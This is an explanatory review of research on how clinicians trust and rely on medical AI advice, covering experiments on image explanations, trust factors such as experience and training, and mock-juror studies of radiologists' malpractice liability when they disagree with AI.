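Heat maps are a weak guide even for a reader who understands them. Suppose a tool reads 80 of 100 X-rays correctly. Its heat map highlights the lungs in 76 of those 80 and in 16 of the 20 it reads incorrectly. When the map highlights the lungs, the tool is right 76 times out of 92, or 83%, which is barely above its overall 80%. When the map highlights somewhere else, the tool is right 4 times out of 8. Readers should therefore recheck the image when the map looks strange, but a sensible map gives them almost no reason to be less careful. *CLIX-M* makes the related point that the same features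 may drive a model's correct and incorrect predictions.

### Arrows on X-rays

In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues tested whether marking the image helps doctors who are not trained to read X-rays. They reused the eight chest X-rays from their 2021 experiment with "CHEST-AI" and "Dr. S. Johnson", this time with 106 radiologists and 117 internal and emergency medicine doctors. Each doctor saw half of the cases with arrows pointing to the area behind the proposed diagnosis and half without. The researchers could analyse only six of the eight cases.

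The non-specialists' accuracy rose by 5.7 percentage points with arrows. The radiologists' accuracy rose by 3.4 points, which could be due to chance, and they had less room to improve. The non-specialists reached 87% accuracy and the radiologists 95% with both arrows and the AI label.

All the advice in this experiment was correct, so a doctor could have scored 100% for accuracy by agreeing with it all eight times without opening an X-ray. The arrows made non-specialists more willing to accept good advice, perhaps because they could see what the written findings described. The experiment didn't test whether the arrows would also have made them more willing to accept bad advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a similar benefit from explanations and has the same limitation.

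The arrows raised ratings of the advice by 0.24 points on a seven-point scale among non-specialists and 0.11 among radiologists. Seeing the tool make mistakes may have a larger effect. In the 2021 experiment, where two of the eight suggestions were wrong, doctors rated correct AI advice without arrows 0.32 points lower than doctors did in 2023. Ratings of a human colleague's correct advice were the same in both years. Gaube and colleagues take this as a sign that people forgive an AI's errors less readily than a person's, though the experiments were two years apart and involved different doctors.

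### A box or an example?

Drew Prinster, Amama Mahmood and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment that included wrong advice, which the arrow experiment lacked. They showed eight chest X-rays to 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists and most of them still in training. The physicians looked at each X-ray first, then saw advice from a simulated tool called ChestAId, which was wrong in two of the eight cases. One group got a "local" explanation, a box around the relevant area of the X-ray. The other got a "global" explanation, a typical X-ray of the proposed diagnosis shown beside the patient's own. Radiologists had prepared both kinds of explanation.

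| | Box on the X-ray | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses when the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Correct diagnoses when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Time spent on right advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Time spent on wrong advice | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

Physicians who saw boxes clearly did better than those who saw examples when the advice was right. When it was wrong, both groups did badly, and the small difference between them could be chance. Over eight cases, physicians who saw boxes would get 6.0 right on average and those who saw examples 5.6. A physician who copied ChestAId every time would also get 6, so the higher score with boxes doesn't show that physicians could spot the errors.

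The researchers also measured "simple trust", which they define as how quickly a physician's final diagnosis moved towards or away from the advice. Physicians agreed faster with boxes than with examples, and the effect was almost the same for correct advice (1.37 on the researchers' statistical scale) as for wrong advice (1.32). The researchers describe this quick agreement as reliance without verification. That may be too harsh, because a box takes less time to check than a second X-ray, and a physician who checked it quickly would get the same score as one who didn't check it at all. But if the boxes had helped physicians recognise bad advice, they should have sped up agreement with correct advice and slowed agreement with wrong advice. Paul Yi, one of the researchers, warned in the RSNA press release against relying too heavily on a computer, because AI is not always right.

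Results for single X-rays suggest that a box is most useful when the abnormality is hard to spot. After correct advice about a rib fracture, 64% of physicians shown a box gave the correct diagnosis, compared with 46% of those shown an example. For a right-sided pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), the figure was 97% in both groups. A fracture is small and easy to overlook among two dozen ribs, and an example from another patient doesn't help to find it. The results for wrong advice varied from case to case, and each figure was based on only 19 to 39 readings.

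ChestAId also showed a confidence level, from 65% to 94%. The researchers chose this number at random, so it was unrelated to whether the advice was right, but physicians could not know this. When the advice was right, non-radiologists did better with boxes than with examples only if the confidence shown was high, and radiologists only if it was low. The boxes were also drawn more tightly when the confidence was high, so either the number or the tighter boxes could explain these differences.

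Neither type of explanation significantly changed how useful the physicians found the advice or how confident they were in their diagnoses. Every group received explanations, so the experiment can't show whether examples were better than no explanation.

### Ten people estimate the age of a fetus

Nicolson and colleagues separated the effects of a prediction and its explanation by adding them one at a time. Nine sonographers (specialists in ultrasound scanning) and one doctor training in obstetrics estimated gestational age, the length of a pregnancy so far, from 65 ultrasound images of fetal heads. Like bone age, gestational age is a number. Sonographers normally measure the head and look up the result on a growth chart, but here they had to judge by eye, which they aren't trained to do.

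In the first stage, they made their estimates from the images alone. At least a day later, they estimated again with the model's prediction, which was a range of about two weeks. After at least another day, they had the same prediction with an explanation, described in the instructions as "this looks like that", which used heat maps and boxes to match parts of the image with parts of earlier scans.

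The average error was 23.5 days without AI, 15.7 with the prediction and 14.3 with the explanation added. The model alone was off by 9.4 days. The prediction accounted for 7.8 of the 9.2 days of improvement. The further 1.4-day improvement after the explanation was added was not statistically significant, and some of it may have come from doing the task for the third time.

A brain-scan experiment in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* produced a similar result. Thirty-five neurosurgeons were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% with a heat map as well. Studies that introduce the prediction and the explanation together can't separate their effects. In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, for instance, doctors given both predicted more accurately whether a lung-cancer treatment would control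 the disease, but the AI's prediction alone might have helped them as much.

The average of 1.4 days hides large differences between the ten participants, whom Nicolson and colleagues numbered from 0 to 9:

| Participant | Change in error with the explanation (days) | Comment on the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −7.1 | Showed where the model was looking, which improved trust |
| 1 | −7.1 | Showed where to look, but was sometimes completely off |
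| 2 | −5.9 | Would be more confident scanning live, with a measurement as a guide |
| 3 | −2.8 | Had little influence; some examples came from quite different stages of pregnancy |
| 4 | −1.1 | Helped |
| 5 | −0.2 | Very confusing; often seemed unrelated to the image |
| 6 | +0.4 | Not very useful; proof of accuracy would be enough |
| 7 | +1.2 | Unclear, so relied on own skill |
| 8 | +4.4 | Lost interest in the model and did not reveal its predictions |
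| 9 | +4.6 | Interesting to see how the model reached its answer |

Changes of about a day in a participant's error mean little. Participants 4 and 6 placed every estimate within the model's range in both stages, so their errors changed only because they picked different days within that range.

Some of the larger changes in accuracy seem to come from participants following the model more or less often. Participant 0 agreed with it on 49% of images before the explanations and 98% after, and became much more accurate. Participant 8's agreement fell from 97% to 69%, and they became less accurate. The model was far better than the participants, so anything that persuaded them to follow it would usually have reduced their errors, even if the explanation contained no useful evidence. Participant 1 is an exception, who improved just as much as Participant 0 but agreed with the model on only 29%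 of images before the explanations and 37% after.

Nicolson and colleagues also measured how far participants moved towards the model, as a share of the initial gap:

weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) ÷ (first estimate − model's estimate)

The average weight people gave the model was 0.65 with the prediction alone and 0.71 with the explanation, which is not a significant change. The ideal weight would have been about 0.76, using the same formula as for bone age and again assuming independent errors. On average, these people relied on the model nearly the right amount, but many individuals relied on it too much or too little.

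A stricter test is whether participants moved towards the model when it was closer to the truth than their own first estimate, and stayed put when it was not. They did so for 65.8% of images with the prediction and 69.2% with the explanation, again not a significant difference. (The test counts only the direction of a move, so one day towards a better answer scores as well as adopting it.)

With the explanations, average agreement with "I trust the algorithm" fell slightly, from 3.3 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, while participants' confidence in their own estimates rose a little. Age, experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit.

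Participants who called the explanations helpful tended to improve more. Nicolson and colleagues conclude that people knew when the explanations were helping them. It is equally possible that those who liked the explanations followed the model more closely and became more accurate as a result. However, intensive-care doctors' ratings of explained dosing advice were not significantly linked to how closely they followed it.

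### Evidence or persuasion?

Explanations have had mixed results. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, found 13 studies of their effect on performance. Five reported an improvement, six no effect and two a decline. Only four of seven imaging studies in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* clearly linked explanations to higher trust, though clinicians may value them, as *Clinician Trust and Human Factors* says. Lower trust can also be a good result, as in two studies mentioned in the 2026 review where explanations reduced trust in wrong advice.

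*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reports that explanations improved clinicians' overall handling of right and wrong recommendations in at least one experiment. The review also links over-reliance to explanations that clinicians found highly reassuring. So the type of explanation matters, and the useful ones seem to point to something the clinician can examine and knows how to judge. For example, if a tool draws a box around a suspected rib fracture, the radiologist can zoom in and see whether the edge of the bone is broken. Urbanside's chest radiologists checked the lung tool's circles in the same way, without any account of how the tool worked.

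Clinicians can check only what an explanation shows them. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, radiologists used a tool that assessed how far a cancer had spread. One type of explanation let them check individual tumour sites but not how the tool used those sites to assign a stage. They most trusted the explanation that most resembled clinical reasoning, though it also took more mental effort.

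An explanation can persuade clinicians without adding evidence. A typical pneumonia X-ray shows a radiologist only what they already know, and it would look just as convincing beside a patient who has something else. A heat map over the lungs does little to distinguish pneumonia from heart failure or COPD, since all three affect the chest. A confidence figure is no more useful unless the hospital has checked it against the tool's past accuracy.

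The same problem arises with written explanations from large language models. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* summarises a 2026 experiment by Spitzer and colleagues in which radiologists diagnosed most accurately and relied on the model more appropriately when it showed step-by-step reasoning. A list of possible diagnoses, a format doctors use every day, made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions. A plausible reason is that radiologists can check each reasoning step against the image, while a list gives them little to check.

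A mark on the image gives clinicians only part of what they need to judge an estimate such as bone age. A map might have shown Urbanside's pediatric radiologists which bones their tool relied on, but not whether its answer or theirs was better.

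## Which traits of clinicians, tasks and workplaces go with more or less trust?

Clinicians can respond differently to the same AI advice and explanation. Researchers have looked for the reasons in the clinicians, their tasks and their workplaces. Most of the factors they have found raise or lower trust overall, but few seem to make clinicians trust the tool more when it is right and less when it is wrong.

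### What 45 studies measured

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* covers 45 studies, each with at least 30 clinicians. In 10 of 11 studies, clinicians' attitudes before they used a tool predicted how readily they accepted its advice. Wrong advice lowered their performance in 9 of 10 studies.

The 10 of 11 studies agree less closely than they appear to, because they measured different things. Only four of the 11 measured trust in AI or technology beforehand. The other seven measured clinicians' confidence in their own ability or compared responses to AI advice and human advice. In the experiment with "CHEST-AI" and "Dr. S. Johnson", the AI label lowered radiologists' ratings but did not significantly affect their diagnoses. That experiment must be among the ten, because the review names only one exception and it is a different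 study.

Of the 45 studies, 33 measured performance, 20 measured attitudes and 18 measured decisions, but only five measured all three. When AI fails to improve performance, a study that measured only performance can't show why. The clinicians may have distrusted the tool, trusted it but kept their own answers, or accepted good and bad advice alike.

None of the 45 studies tested whether clinicians' prior attitudes affected their performance, so the evidence can't show that clinicians who like AI make better decisions with it, or that hospitals should try to make the others like it more. Suppose a more favourable attitude leads doctors to accept an extra 10% of the advice they disagree with, whether it is right or wrong. At a hospital where the tool is right in 70 of 100 disagreements and the doctors are right in the other 30, this brings 7 more corrections and 3 more errors. At a hospital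 where the tool is right in only 30, it brings 3 more corrections and 7 more errors. A study that measured only attitudes and acceptance would get the same result at both hospitals.

Only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinical settings, and only one followed clinicians over time. Much of the evidence on trust is also self-reported. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* includes 57 studies that measured trust, and 41 of them used self-reports.

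### Dermatologists who trusted the tool more

The 223 dermatologists in the experiment by Küper and colleagues had 0 to 50 years of experience, with an average of 15.5. Each rated 24 skin lesions, knowing that the AI was right about 80% of the time, and completed questionnaires about their personality and their trust in the tool.

Dermatologists who rated their trust one point higher on a five-point scale switched to correct AI advice about 5 percentage points more often and resisted wrong advice about 7 percentage points less often. Those with higher trust relied more on the advice whether it was right or wrong, and were no better at spotting errors.

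More trust would still have helped slightly in this experiment. On average, a dermatologist was wrong and the AI right on 6.2 of the 24 lesions, and the dermatologist was right and the AI wrong on 2.6. If trust caused the difference in reliance, one more point of trust would have added about 0.31 corrections and 0.18 errors over the 24 lesions, a net gain of one correct answer in roughly 180 lesions. With a less accurate tool, the same increase in trust could have added more errors than corrections.

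The paper reports that trust explained 24% of the variation in whether dermatologists switched to right advice and 21% in whether they resisted wrong advice, but its own test statistics imply about 6% and 4%. The printed figures seem to be unsquared correlations. The dermatologists also rated their trust after using the tool, so following the advice may have increased their trust, rather than trust leading them to follow the advice.

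A general tendency to trust technology had a similar but smaller effect. Through its effect on trust in the tool, each extra point on a five-point scale went with 2.5 points more switching to right advice and 3 points less resistance to wrong advice. Experience had the opposite effect, also through trust in the tool, with 20 more years of practice going with about two points less switching and two points more resistance. Küper and colleagues found no significant effect of enjoying technology, feeling in control of it or enjoying difficult thinking.

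Experts were also less trusting than non-experts in four of the five studies that compared their attitudes in the 2026 review. The reviewers suggest that this is roughly appropriate for experts as a group, because they have less to gain from AI. That explanation doesn't fit the dermatologists well, because without AI, those with more than five years of experience were right 64.1% of the time, compared with 63.5% for those with less. The tool was right 80% of the time, so the experienced dermatologists had little reason to be more sceptical of it.

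Health Education England's *Understanding healthcare workers' confidence in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2022) describes similar attitudes in the English health service. The interviewees included healthcare workers, developers, regulators and academics (*Chapter 1*). Some experts thought AI suggestions were at best as good as their own judgment, while other interviewees worried that junior clinicians would accept AI advice too readily when treating conditions they knew little about. Junior clinicians may have more to gain from good advice in these cases, but are also less able to recognise bad advice. Experiments on how radiologists' experience relates to automation bias have had mixed results.

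### How nurses' trust changed after an error

Clinicians who use a tool repeatedly can also learn from its mistakes. In the experiment by Choudhury and colleagues, the 68 clinicians, mostly nurses, found out after each case whether the tool's recommendation had been right. They gained 10 points for a good decision to accept or reject it and lost 10 for a bad one. The first four recommendations were right and the next two were wrong.

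Each half of the participants saw a different set of 21 cases. In the first set, average trust rose from 5.04 to 5.38 out of 7 over the four correct recommendations, then fell to 3.56 at the first wrong one. Participants gave this rating before they learned the advice was wrong, so they must have noticed something implausible in the recommendation. Even so, 28 of the 68 accepted it.

Repeated errors did not have a consistent effect on trust. In the first set of cases, trust fell by about 0.06 points per case, or just over a point over the whole set. In the second set, which had just as many errors, trust did not fall. The sets differed in their patients, the order of some errors and the time allowed, so the experiment can't show which of these differences mattered.

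When participants trusted one recommendation a point more than usual, they trusted the next one about 0.27 points more, after adjustment for whether that advice was right. They may have remembered how the tool had just performed, or simply given similar ratings to consecutive cases. Carrying trust over makes sense when errors cluster, for instance because a laboratory has changed how it reports a result, but when errors are scattered it leads clinicians to doubt good advice because the last advice was bad.

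By case 17, participants had seen at least seven wrong recommendations, but 53 of the 68 still accepted the correct one they received.

The table shows which characteristics went with higher or lower overall trust in the experiment. It also shows which went with a better or worse ability to tell right advice from wrong, measured by the gap between ratings of the two (about 0.8 points on average).

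| Characteristic | Overall trust | Gap between right and wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Intention to use AI, per point on a five-point scale | 0.39 higher | No clear difference |
| General trust in AI beforehand | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| More than 10 years of experience | No clear difference | 0.70 wider |
| Self-confidence, per point on a five-point scale | No clear difference | 0.36 wider |
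| Case that the participant found harder | 0.47 lower | 0.33 narrower |

Clinicians who wanted to use AI trusted its advice more, whether it was right or wrong. Experienced and self-confident clinicians did not trust it more or less overall, but they distinguished better between right and wrong advice in their ratings. When clinicians found a case difficult, they trusted the advice less and were worse at judging it.

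The results in the last column are tentative. Choudhury and colleagues tested many possible influences in only 68 people, and they treat these findings as ideas for further research. They did not report whether clinicians whose ratings better distinguished right from wrong advice also rejected more of the wrong advice.

### Less trust for sicker patients

The acute-care survey in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* asked 57 clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta whether they would trust AI recommendations for four kinds of patient. Most worked in intensive care or emergency departments.

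| Patient | Would somewhat or strongly trust AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Stable, on a ward | 43 of 57 (75%) | 63% to 85% |
| Deteriorating, on a ward | 27 of 57 (47%) | 35% to 60% |
| In the emergency department, cause of illness unclear | 25 of 57 (44%) | 32% to 57% |
| Critically ill, in intensive care | 25 of 57 (44%) | 32% to 57% |

The same people answered all four questions, so the fall from 75% to 44% can't be due to differences between groups of respondents. A fall this large is also unlikely to be due to chance, even in such a small survey. Trust did not differ significantly among the three less stable kinds of patient, so respondents may mainly have distinguished stable patients from all others.

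The survey is weaker evidence of how most clinicians would answer, and it can't show how they would act. The 57 respondents were volunteers, and nobody knows how many people saw the invitation. Thirty-five of the respondents had never used AI in clinical practice. Several of the researchers were working on a trial of an AI alert, which could have affected how they framed the results.

The survey also can't show whether the drop in trust was justified, because its questions described patients but not a particular tool with a known accuracy. Clinicians should trust a tool less for critically ill patients if it makes more mistakes with them. Even if the tool is just as accurate for these patients, clinicians may reasonably demand more evidence when an error could kill within hours. But if a delay is as dangerous as an error, extra doubt about an equally accurate tool could also cause harm.

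Severity of illness may not be the only thing that matters for trust. The researchers asked three doctors and two other clinicians about one patient with septic shock. The clinicians were sceptical of AI for routine early steps, such as giving initial fluids and choosing antibiotics, but more open to it for later decisions about fluids, vasopressors and steroids for the same patient. They seem to have wanted help where there was more room for judgment. With five people, this is only an illustration.

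Health Education England's interviewees expected clinicians to have more confidence in a tool with less serious consequences, such as one that moves urgent cases up a queue without changing the care anyone eventually receives. Urbanside's managers were more comfortable with their chest X-ray tool for much the same reason.

### Colleagues' opinions and local tests

Clinicians often form an opinion of a tool before they use it. In *Trust in Clinical AI*, Browne, Bakker and colleagues treat trust as a process that begins while developers are building the tool and lasts as long as the hospital uses it. They based the argument on published cases and collected no new data. Three of the five researchers worked for Philips, which sells medical equipment and software.

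One of their cases is Sepsis Watch at Duke University Hospital. Its developers met monthly with emergency department leaders, and they trained nurses during the first two weeks of the pilot. After a month, they presented feedback to the tool's oversight committee, which then changed how staff worked with the tool. These meetings could raise trust by building personal relationships, but they also gave staff a way to report problems and get them fixed.

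Browne and colleagues also argue that a respected senior clinician's opinion of a tool influences the rest of the team. Interviewees in Health Education England's *strategy and culture* likewise thought that support from peers and experts could increase confidence. Clinicians came to trust TREWS, the Johns Hopkins sepsis tool, partly through such support. But a colleague's endorsement makes trust more accurate only if that colleague knows how well the tool performs. A senior doctor who likes a poor tool can lead a whole department to trust it.

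Local testing can show staff whether a tool suits their own patients and equipment. Unlike an endorsement, it should raise trust in a good tool and lower trust in a bad one. Health Education England's *4.3 Local validation* reports that staff may be uneasy about a tool if they can't find this out, and it warns against "blind" acceptance of tests done elsewhere. Such caution was justified at Urbanside, where all five tools that managers tried did worse than expected on the hospital's own images.

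Few clinicians have time to run these tests, and some may not want to be responsible for approving AI tools. Interviewees suggested giving the work to clinical scientists or a central organisation. Staff at smaller hospitals have fewer chances to take part in such research, so they may have to depend more on other people's results.

A tool can also show its users when not to trust it. Browne and colleagues report that 48% of radiologists in the BoneXpert survey said the software's rejection of unsuitable X-rays was important to building their trust. Published evidence and performance data mattered to more of them (71%), but average performance in a published study doesn't show whether the software is reliable on a particular X-ray.

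### Training and time to check

Of the 22 respondents in the Emory survey who had used AI at work, 12 named insufficient training as a barrier and 12 named lack of trust. Most of the 11 clinicians interviewed separately wanted to learn from "super users" rather than from an online course. Super users are colleagues who know the new system well and can answer questions during a shift.

Training clinicians in how AI works may not be enough. Education did not affect trust in one study in the 2026 review, but in another, clinicians trusted a tool more after seeing its performance figures. Two other studies found that knowing more about AI either made no difference to clinicians' decisions or made them worse. Practice on cases with known answers might be more useful. Browne and colleagues cite pathologists who wanted to compare their own diagnoses with an AI tool's on such cases, which could show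 them where the tool tends to fail.

Time pressure can increase or decrease reliance on AI. In one experiment in the 2026 review, a time limit made clinicians less accurate without AI. With AI, they relied on it and did as well as clinicians who had no limit. Urbanside's breast radiologists were also short of time but disregarded most of their tool's marks. This may be because a ready-made answer saves time, while extra marks take time to check. Neither response depends on whether the tool is right. More time would allow clinicians to look for evidence against a result, but they may not do so.

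The nurse experiment doesn't clearly show whether a time limit affects how often people accept wrong recommendations. Participants with a 45-second limit accepted 189 of 374 wrong recommendations, and those without a limit accepted 185. But the two groups saw different cases and differed in experience, which could have hidden an effect of the time limit. Of the 34 people with the limit, 25 had more than 10 years of experience, compared with 13 of the 34 without it.

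## How does the fear of being sued affect agreement with AI?

Clinicians may consider how a decision would look in court. A radiologist signs the report and is responsible for its contents, even if an AI tool contributed to it. If the hospital keeps the AI result, a patient's lawyer can later show that the software marked a cancer that the radiologist left out of the report.

A patient who sues a US doctor for malpractice generally has to show that the doctor breached a duty of care and that the breach caused harm. The usual test for a breach is whether a reasonably careful doctor would have acted differently in the same situation. Careful radiologists miss some abnormalities, so a missed cancer isn't automatically a breach. But if an AI tool marked the cancer on the image, jurors may conclude that a careful radiologist would have seen it.

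Dismissing an AI's mark on a scan is legally riskier for a radiologist than accepting it. Accepting a false mark usually leads to an extra scan or biopsy, and a patient who turns out to be healthy has less reason to sue. If the radiologist dismisses a true mark, the patient may die and the family may sue. Fear of a lawsuit could therefore lead to defensive agreement, in which a doctor goes along with the AI to avoid blame without believing it is right.

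### A missed brain bleed and a missed lung cancer

Michael Bernstein, a psychologist at Brown University, and colleagues tested how potential jurors judge a radiologist who misses something on a scan. The journal *NEJM AI* published their experiment on 22 May 2025. The participants were 1,334 US adults aged 18 to 89 whose primary language was English, according to 2 Minute Medicine, a medical news site.

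In one hypothetical lawsuit, a radiologist missed a brain bleed on a CT scan and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In the other, a radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died. The researchers varied whether an AI tool had flagged the abnormality, had also missed it, or had not been used.

Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* that when the radiologist missed an abnormality the AI had flagged, 72.9% of participants sided with the plaintiff in the brain case and 78.7% in the cancer case. Participants sided with the plaintiff less often when the AI had missed it too. They also judged the radiologist more harshly for contradicting a correct AI than for making the same mistake without AI. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein warns that a radiologist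 who contradicts a correct AI could be legally worse off than if they had not had AI at all.

Jurors have some reason to make this distinction. A radiologist who has seen a mark knows where to look again, so missing the bleed after a warning is arguably worse than missing it without one. Bernstein offered a different explanation in an interview with AJMC (2026), the website of *The American Journal of Managed Care*. He thinks people tend to overestimate AI's accuracy, which would make any disagreement with it look like the doctor's fault.

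### What an error rate tells a juror

Another part of the experiment gives some support to Bernstein's explanation. Fewer participants sided against the radiologist when they knew how often the AI was wrong. One measure of this is the false discovery rate, the share of a tool's flags that are false, which equals 100% minus the positive predictive value.

For example, suppose a tool analyses 1,000 head scans, 40 of which show a bleed. It correctly flags 36 of the 40 and wrongly flags 48 of the other 960. Of its 84 flags, 48 are false, a false discovery rate of 57%. A careful radiologist who checks all 84 might dismiss 46 of the false flags and, by mistake, one of the true ones, so 46 of the 47 dismissals are right. Of those 47 patients, only the one with a bleed has a reason to sue, so a jury would hear about that dismissal and not the 46 correct ones.

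Telling jurors an AI tool's error rate gives them some idea of the decisions they don't see. It can't excuse a radiologist who never looked at the flagged area, because a 43% chance of a bleed clearly deserves a look. It could also hurt the defence if only 2% of the tool's flags were false, because dismissing a flag could then look worse.

A hospital also needs an error rate that applies to its own patients. If a tool does worse there than its published scores suggest, as at Urbanside, the published error rate could lead a jury to think the tool was more reliable than it was for the radiologist.

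### Reading the scan once or twice

In March 2026, Bernstein and colleagues published a second experiment in *Nature Health*, with 282 participants. Penn State, whose researchers took part, reports that the team reused a hypothetical case from their earlier work, in which the AI flagged an abnormality that the radiologist missed. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the result.

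Nearly 75% of participants found a breach of duty when the radiologist had read the scan once, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it twice. If half of the participants saw each version, the true difference could be about 11 to 33 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

In the second version, the radiologist missed the abnormality twice and the patient was no better off, yet participants were more forgiving. They seem to have judged the radiologist's effort as well as the outcome.

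AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that a single reading may look like passive deference to the AI. That fits poorly with a radiologist who has just contradicted the AI. A simpler explanation is that the radiologist who read the scan once appeared to have done less work.

Repeating an analysis by hand can therefore have a legal value separate from its diagnostic value. A manual bone-age reading that could not change the child's treatment has no medical benefit, but it could still help to show that the radiologist exercised independent judgment, provided there is a record of it. (The mock jurors did not consider a bone-age case, so this is an extrapolation.)

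Bernstein and colleagues expect reading twice would also reduce automation bias and improve accuracy, but they present this as theory. In the Milan mammogram experiment, forming an opinion first gave radiologists little protection against wrong advice. The order of human and AI reading may matter more with other tools or tasks. Reading twice can take longer, and a department might accept the delay for legal reasons even if its radiologists found no more cancers.

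### From mock jurors to real verdicts

The percentages in these experiments are shares of individual participants, not chances of losing a trial. The participants judged short hypothetical cases without deliberating with other jurors. Deliberation could turn a modest difference between individuals into a large difference between juries.

Suppose a court drew 12-person juries at random from people like those in the *Nature Health* experiment. If each juror held the opinion they gave there, the juries would begin as follows:

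| Radiologist's reading | Individuals finding a breach | Juries with a majority for breach | Evenly split juries | Juries with a majority against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once, after the AI result | 75% | 95% | 4% | 1% |
| Before and after the AI result | 53% | 47% | 22% | 31% |

If the jury's initial majority always won, the second reading would cut the radiologist's risk of losing on this question roughly in half. Real trials are less predictable. Both sides call expert witnesses, many courts require more than a simple majority, and a patient who proves a breach must also prove that it caused the harm. Most malpractice claims never reach a jury.

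Few real verdicts exist to compare with the mock ones. Experts told Bettelheim that courts have set few precedents on how AI changes liability in fields such as radiology. AJMC notes that the *Nature Health* experiment can't predict real outcomes and that its results may not apply more widely.

### When the AI is wrong

The mock-jury cases provide more evidence about how jurors treat radiologists who contradict a correct AI than about how they treat those who follow a wrong one. The closest evidence on following a wrong AI comes from the versions of the *NEJM AI* cases in which the AI also missed the abnormality. Participants were more lenient toward the radiologist in those versions than when the AI had flagged it. But the radiologist and the AI could have missed the abnormality independently, so these versions don't test how jurors treat a radiologist whom the AI misled.

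The comparison also doesn't show that agreeing with AI protects a radiologist. That would require participants to judge the radiologist more leniently when the AI had made the same mistake than when there was no AI.

A radiologist might notice a possible cancer, see that the AI has marked nothing, and leave it out of the report. Something like this may have happened with the cancers that the AI left unmarked in the British screening experiment. According to AJMC, nobody knows whether reading the scan twice would reduce liability in such a case. It might even increase liability, because if the hospital had saved the first reading, the patient's lawyer could show that the radiologist had found the cancer and then left it out.

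Neither experiment covered false alarms. A patient could sue if a radiologist accepted an AI's false alarm and the resulting biopsy caused serious bleeding. Jurors might blame the radiologist for trusting the AI, or they might think it was careful to follow up on the warning.

### Do doctors agree with AI to avoid lawsuits?

The mock-jury experiments measured the opinions of potential jurors, not whether radiologists know about those opinions or change their reports because of them. Bernstein told Bettelheim that he worries about defensive medicine, in which doctors order extra scans and examinations that raise costs and make patients anxious. That prediction is plausible, but his experiments did not test it.

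A rough calculation shows how defensive agreement could work. Suppose a radiologist recommends a follow-up scan when a spot has more than a 3% chance of being cancer, because above that level the risk of wrongly dismissing it outweighs the trouble of ordering the scan. If a stored AI mark makes a wrong dismissal 50% worse for the radiologist, the cut-off falls to about 2%. The radiologist would now order scans for 100 patients who each have a 2.5% chance of cancer. Two or three of them would have cancer, and the other 97 or so would have a scan they didn't need.

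Agreeing with an AI tool for fear of being sued can help radiologists find some cancers, but it can also cause unnecessary tests. It would also make them rely on the tool more without trusting it more. A hospital that counted how often its radiologists accepted the tool's marks might conclude that they had come to trust it, when they were only protecting themselves. The pressure to agree would be about the same for true and false marks, so it would not help radiologists tell them apart.

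Other evidence suggests that clinicians can over-rely on AI without fearing a lawsuit, and that such fear doesn't always lead to over-reliance. In the experiments with planted errors, radiologists followed wrong advice even though no patient could sue them. Urbanside's breast radiologists dismissed most of their tool's marks every day, despite any legal risk. They might have dismissed more without that risk, but the fieldwork can't show this.

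In a 2026 survey by the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' organisation, physicians ranked clear liability rules highest among the regulatory measures that would build their trust in AI and encourage them to use it. But the most common uses of AI in the survey were summarising research and writing clinical notes. The ranking reflects what doctors want from regulators and doesn't show how a radiologist handles a doubtful mark.

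A direct test would have radiologists read the same scans under two rules, one in which the hospital stores the AI's marks and one in which it deletes them. If they accepted more marks when the hospital stored them, fear of a lawsuit would be a likely reason.

### The American Medical Association's proposal

On 9 November 2026, the AMA's House of Delegates voted to seek laws that protect doctors who decline to use an AI tool or follow its recommendation. According to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*, the policy also holds that when a defective AI product harms a patient, the vendor, manufacturer or distributor should be liable instead of the doctor.

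The AMA had already argued for dividing responsibility. Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* that its October brief gives doctors, developers and health care organisations separate duties. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, adds that the brief criticises indemnification clauses, which are contract terms under which one party, such as a hospital, agrees to cover another's legal losses.

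The case for shielding doctors from liability is strongest when a doctor has examined an AI's mark and found good reason to reject it. Doctors can hardly exercise independent judgment if a jury treats every disagreement with AI as negligence. Johns Hopkins researchers cited by Bettelheim found that people consistently viewed doctors as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. They argue that responsibility shifts unduly to doctors because people see doctors as controlling the technology.

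However, legal protection could also weaken doctors' incentive to check AI results. A law that protected every rejection of an AI result would cover even a radiologist who dismissed one without looking at the flagged area. A law that made vendors pay for AI errors could likewise protect a radiologist who copied a result that a brief check would have shown to be wrong. The size of the effect would depend on the law's wording and on how carefully doctors would check results anyway for their patients' sake. No experiment has compared doctors' checking with and without such protection.

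The definition of "defective" would be especially important. If a vendor states that its tool misses 5% of cancers and the tool performs as described, a court might find no defect when it misses one, and the patient's lawyers would seek damages from the radiologist instead. If every miss counted as a defect, vendors would pay for misses even though they had disclosed the error rate and a radiologist was there to catch them.

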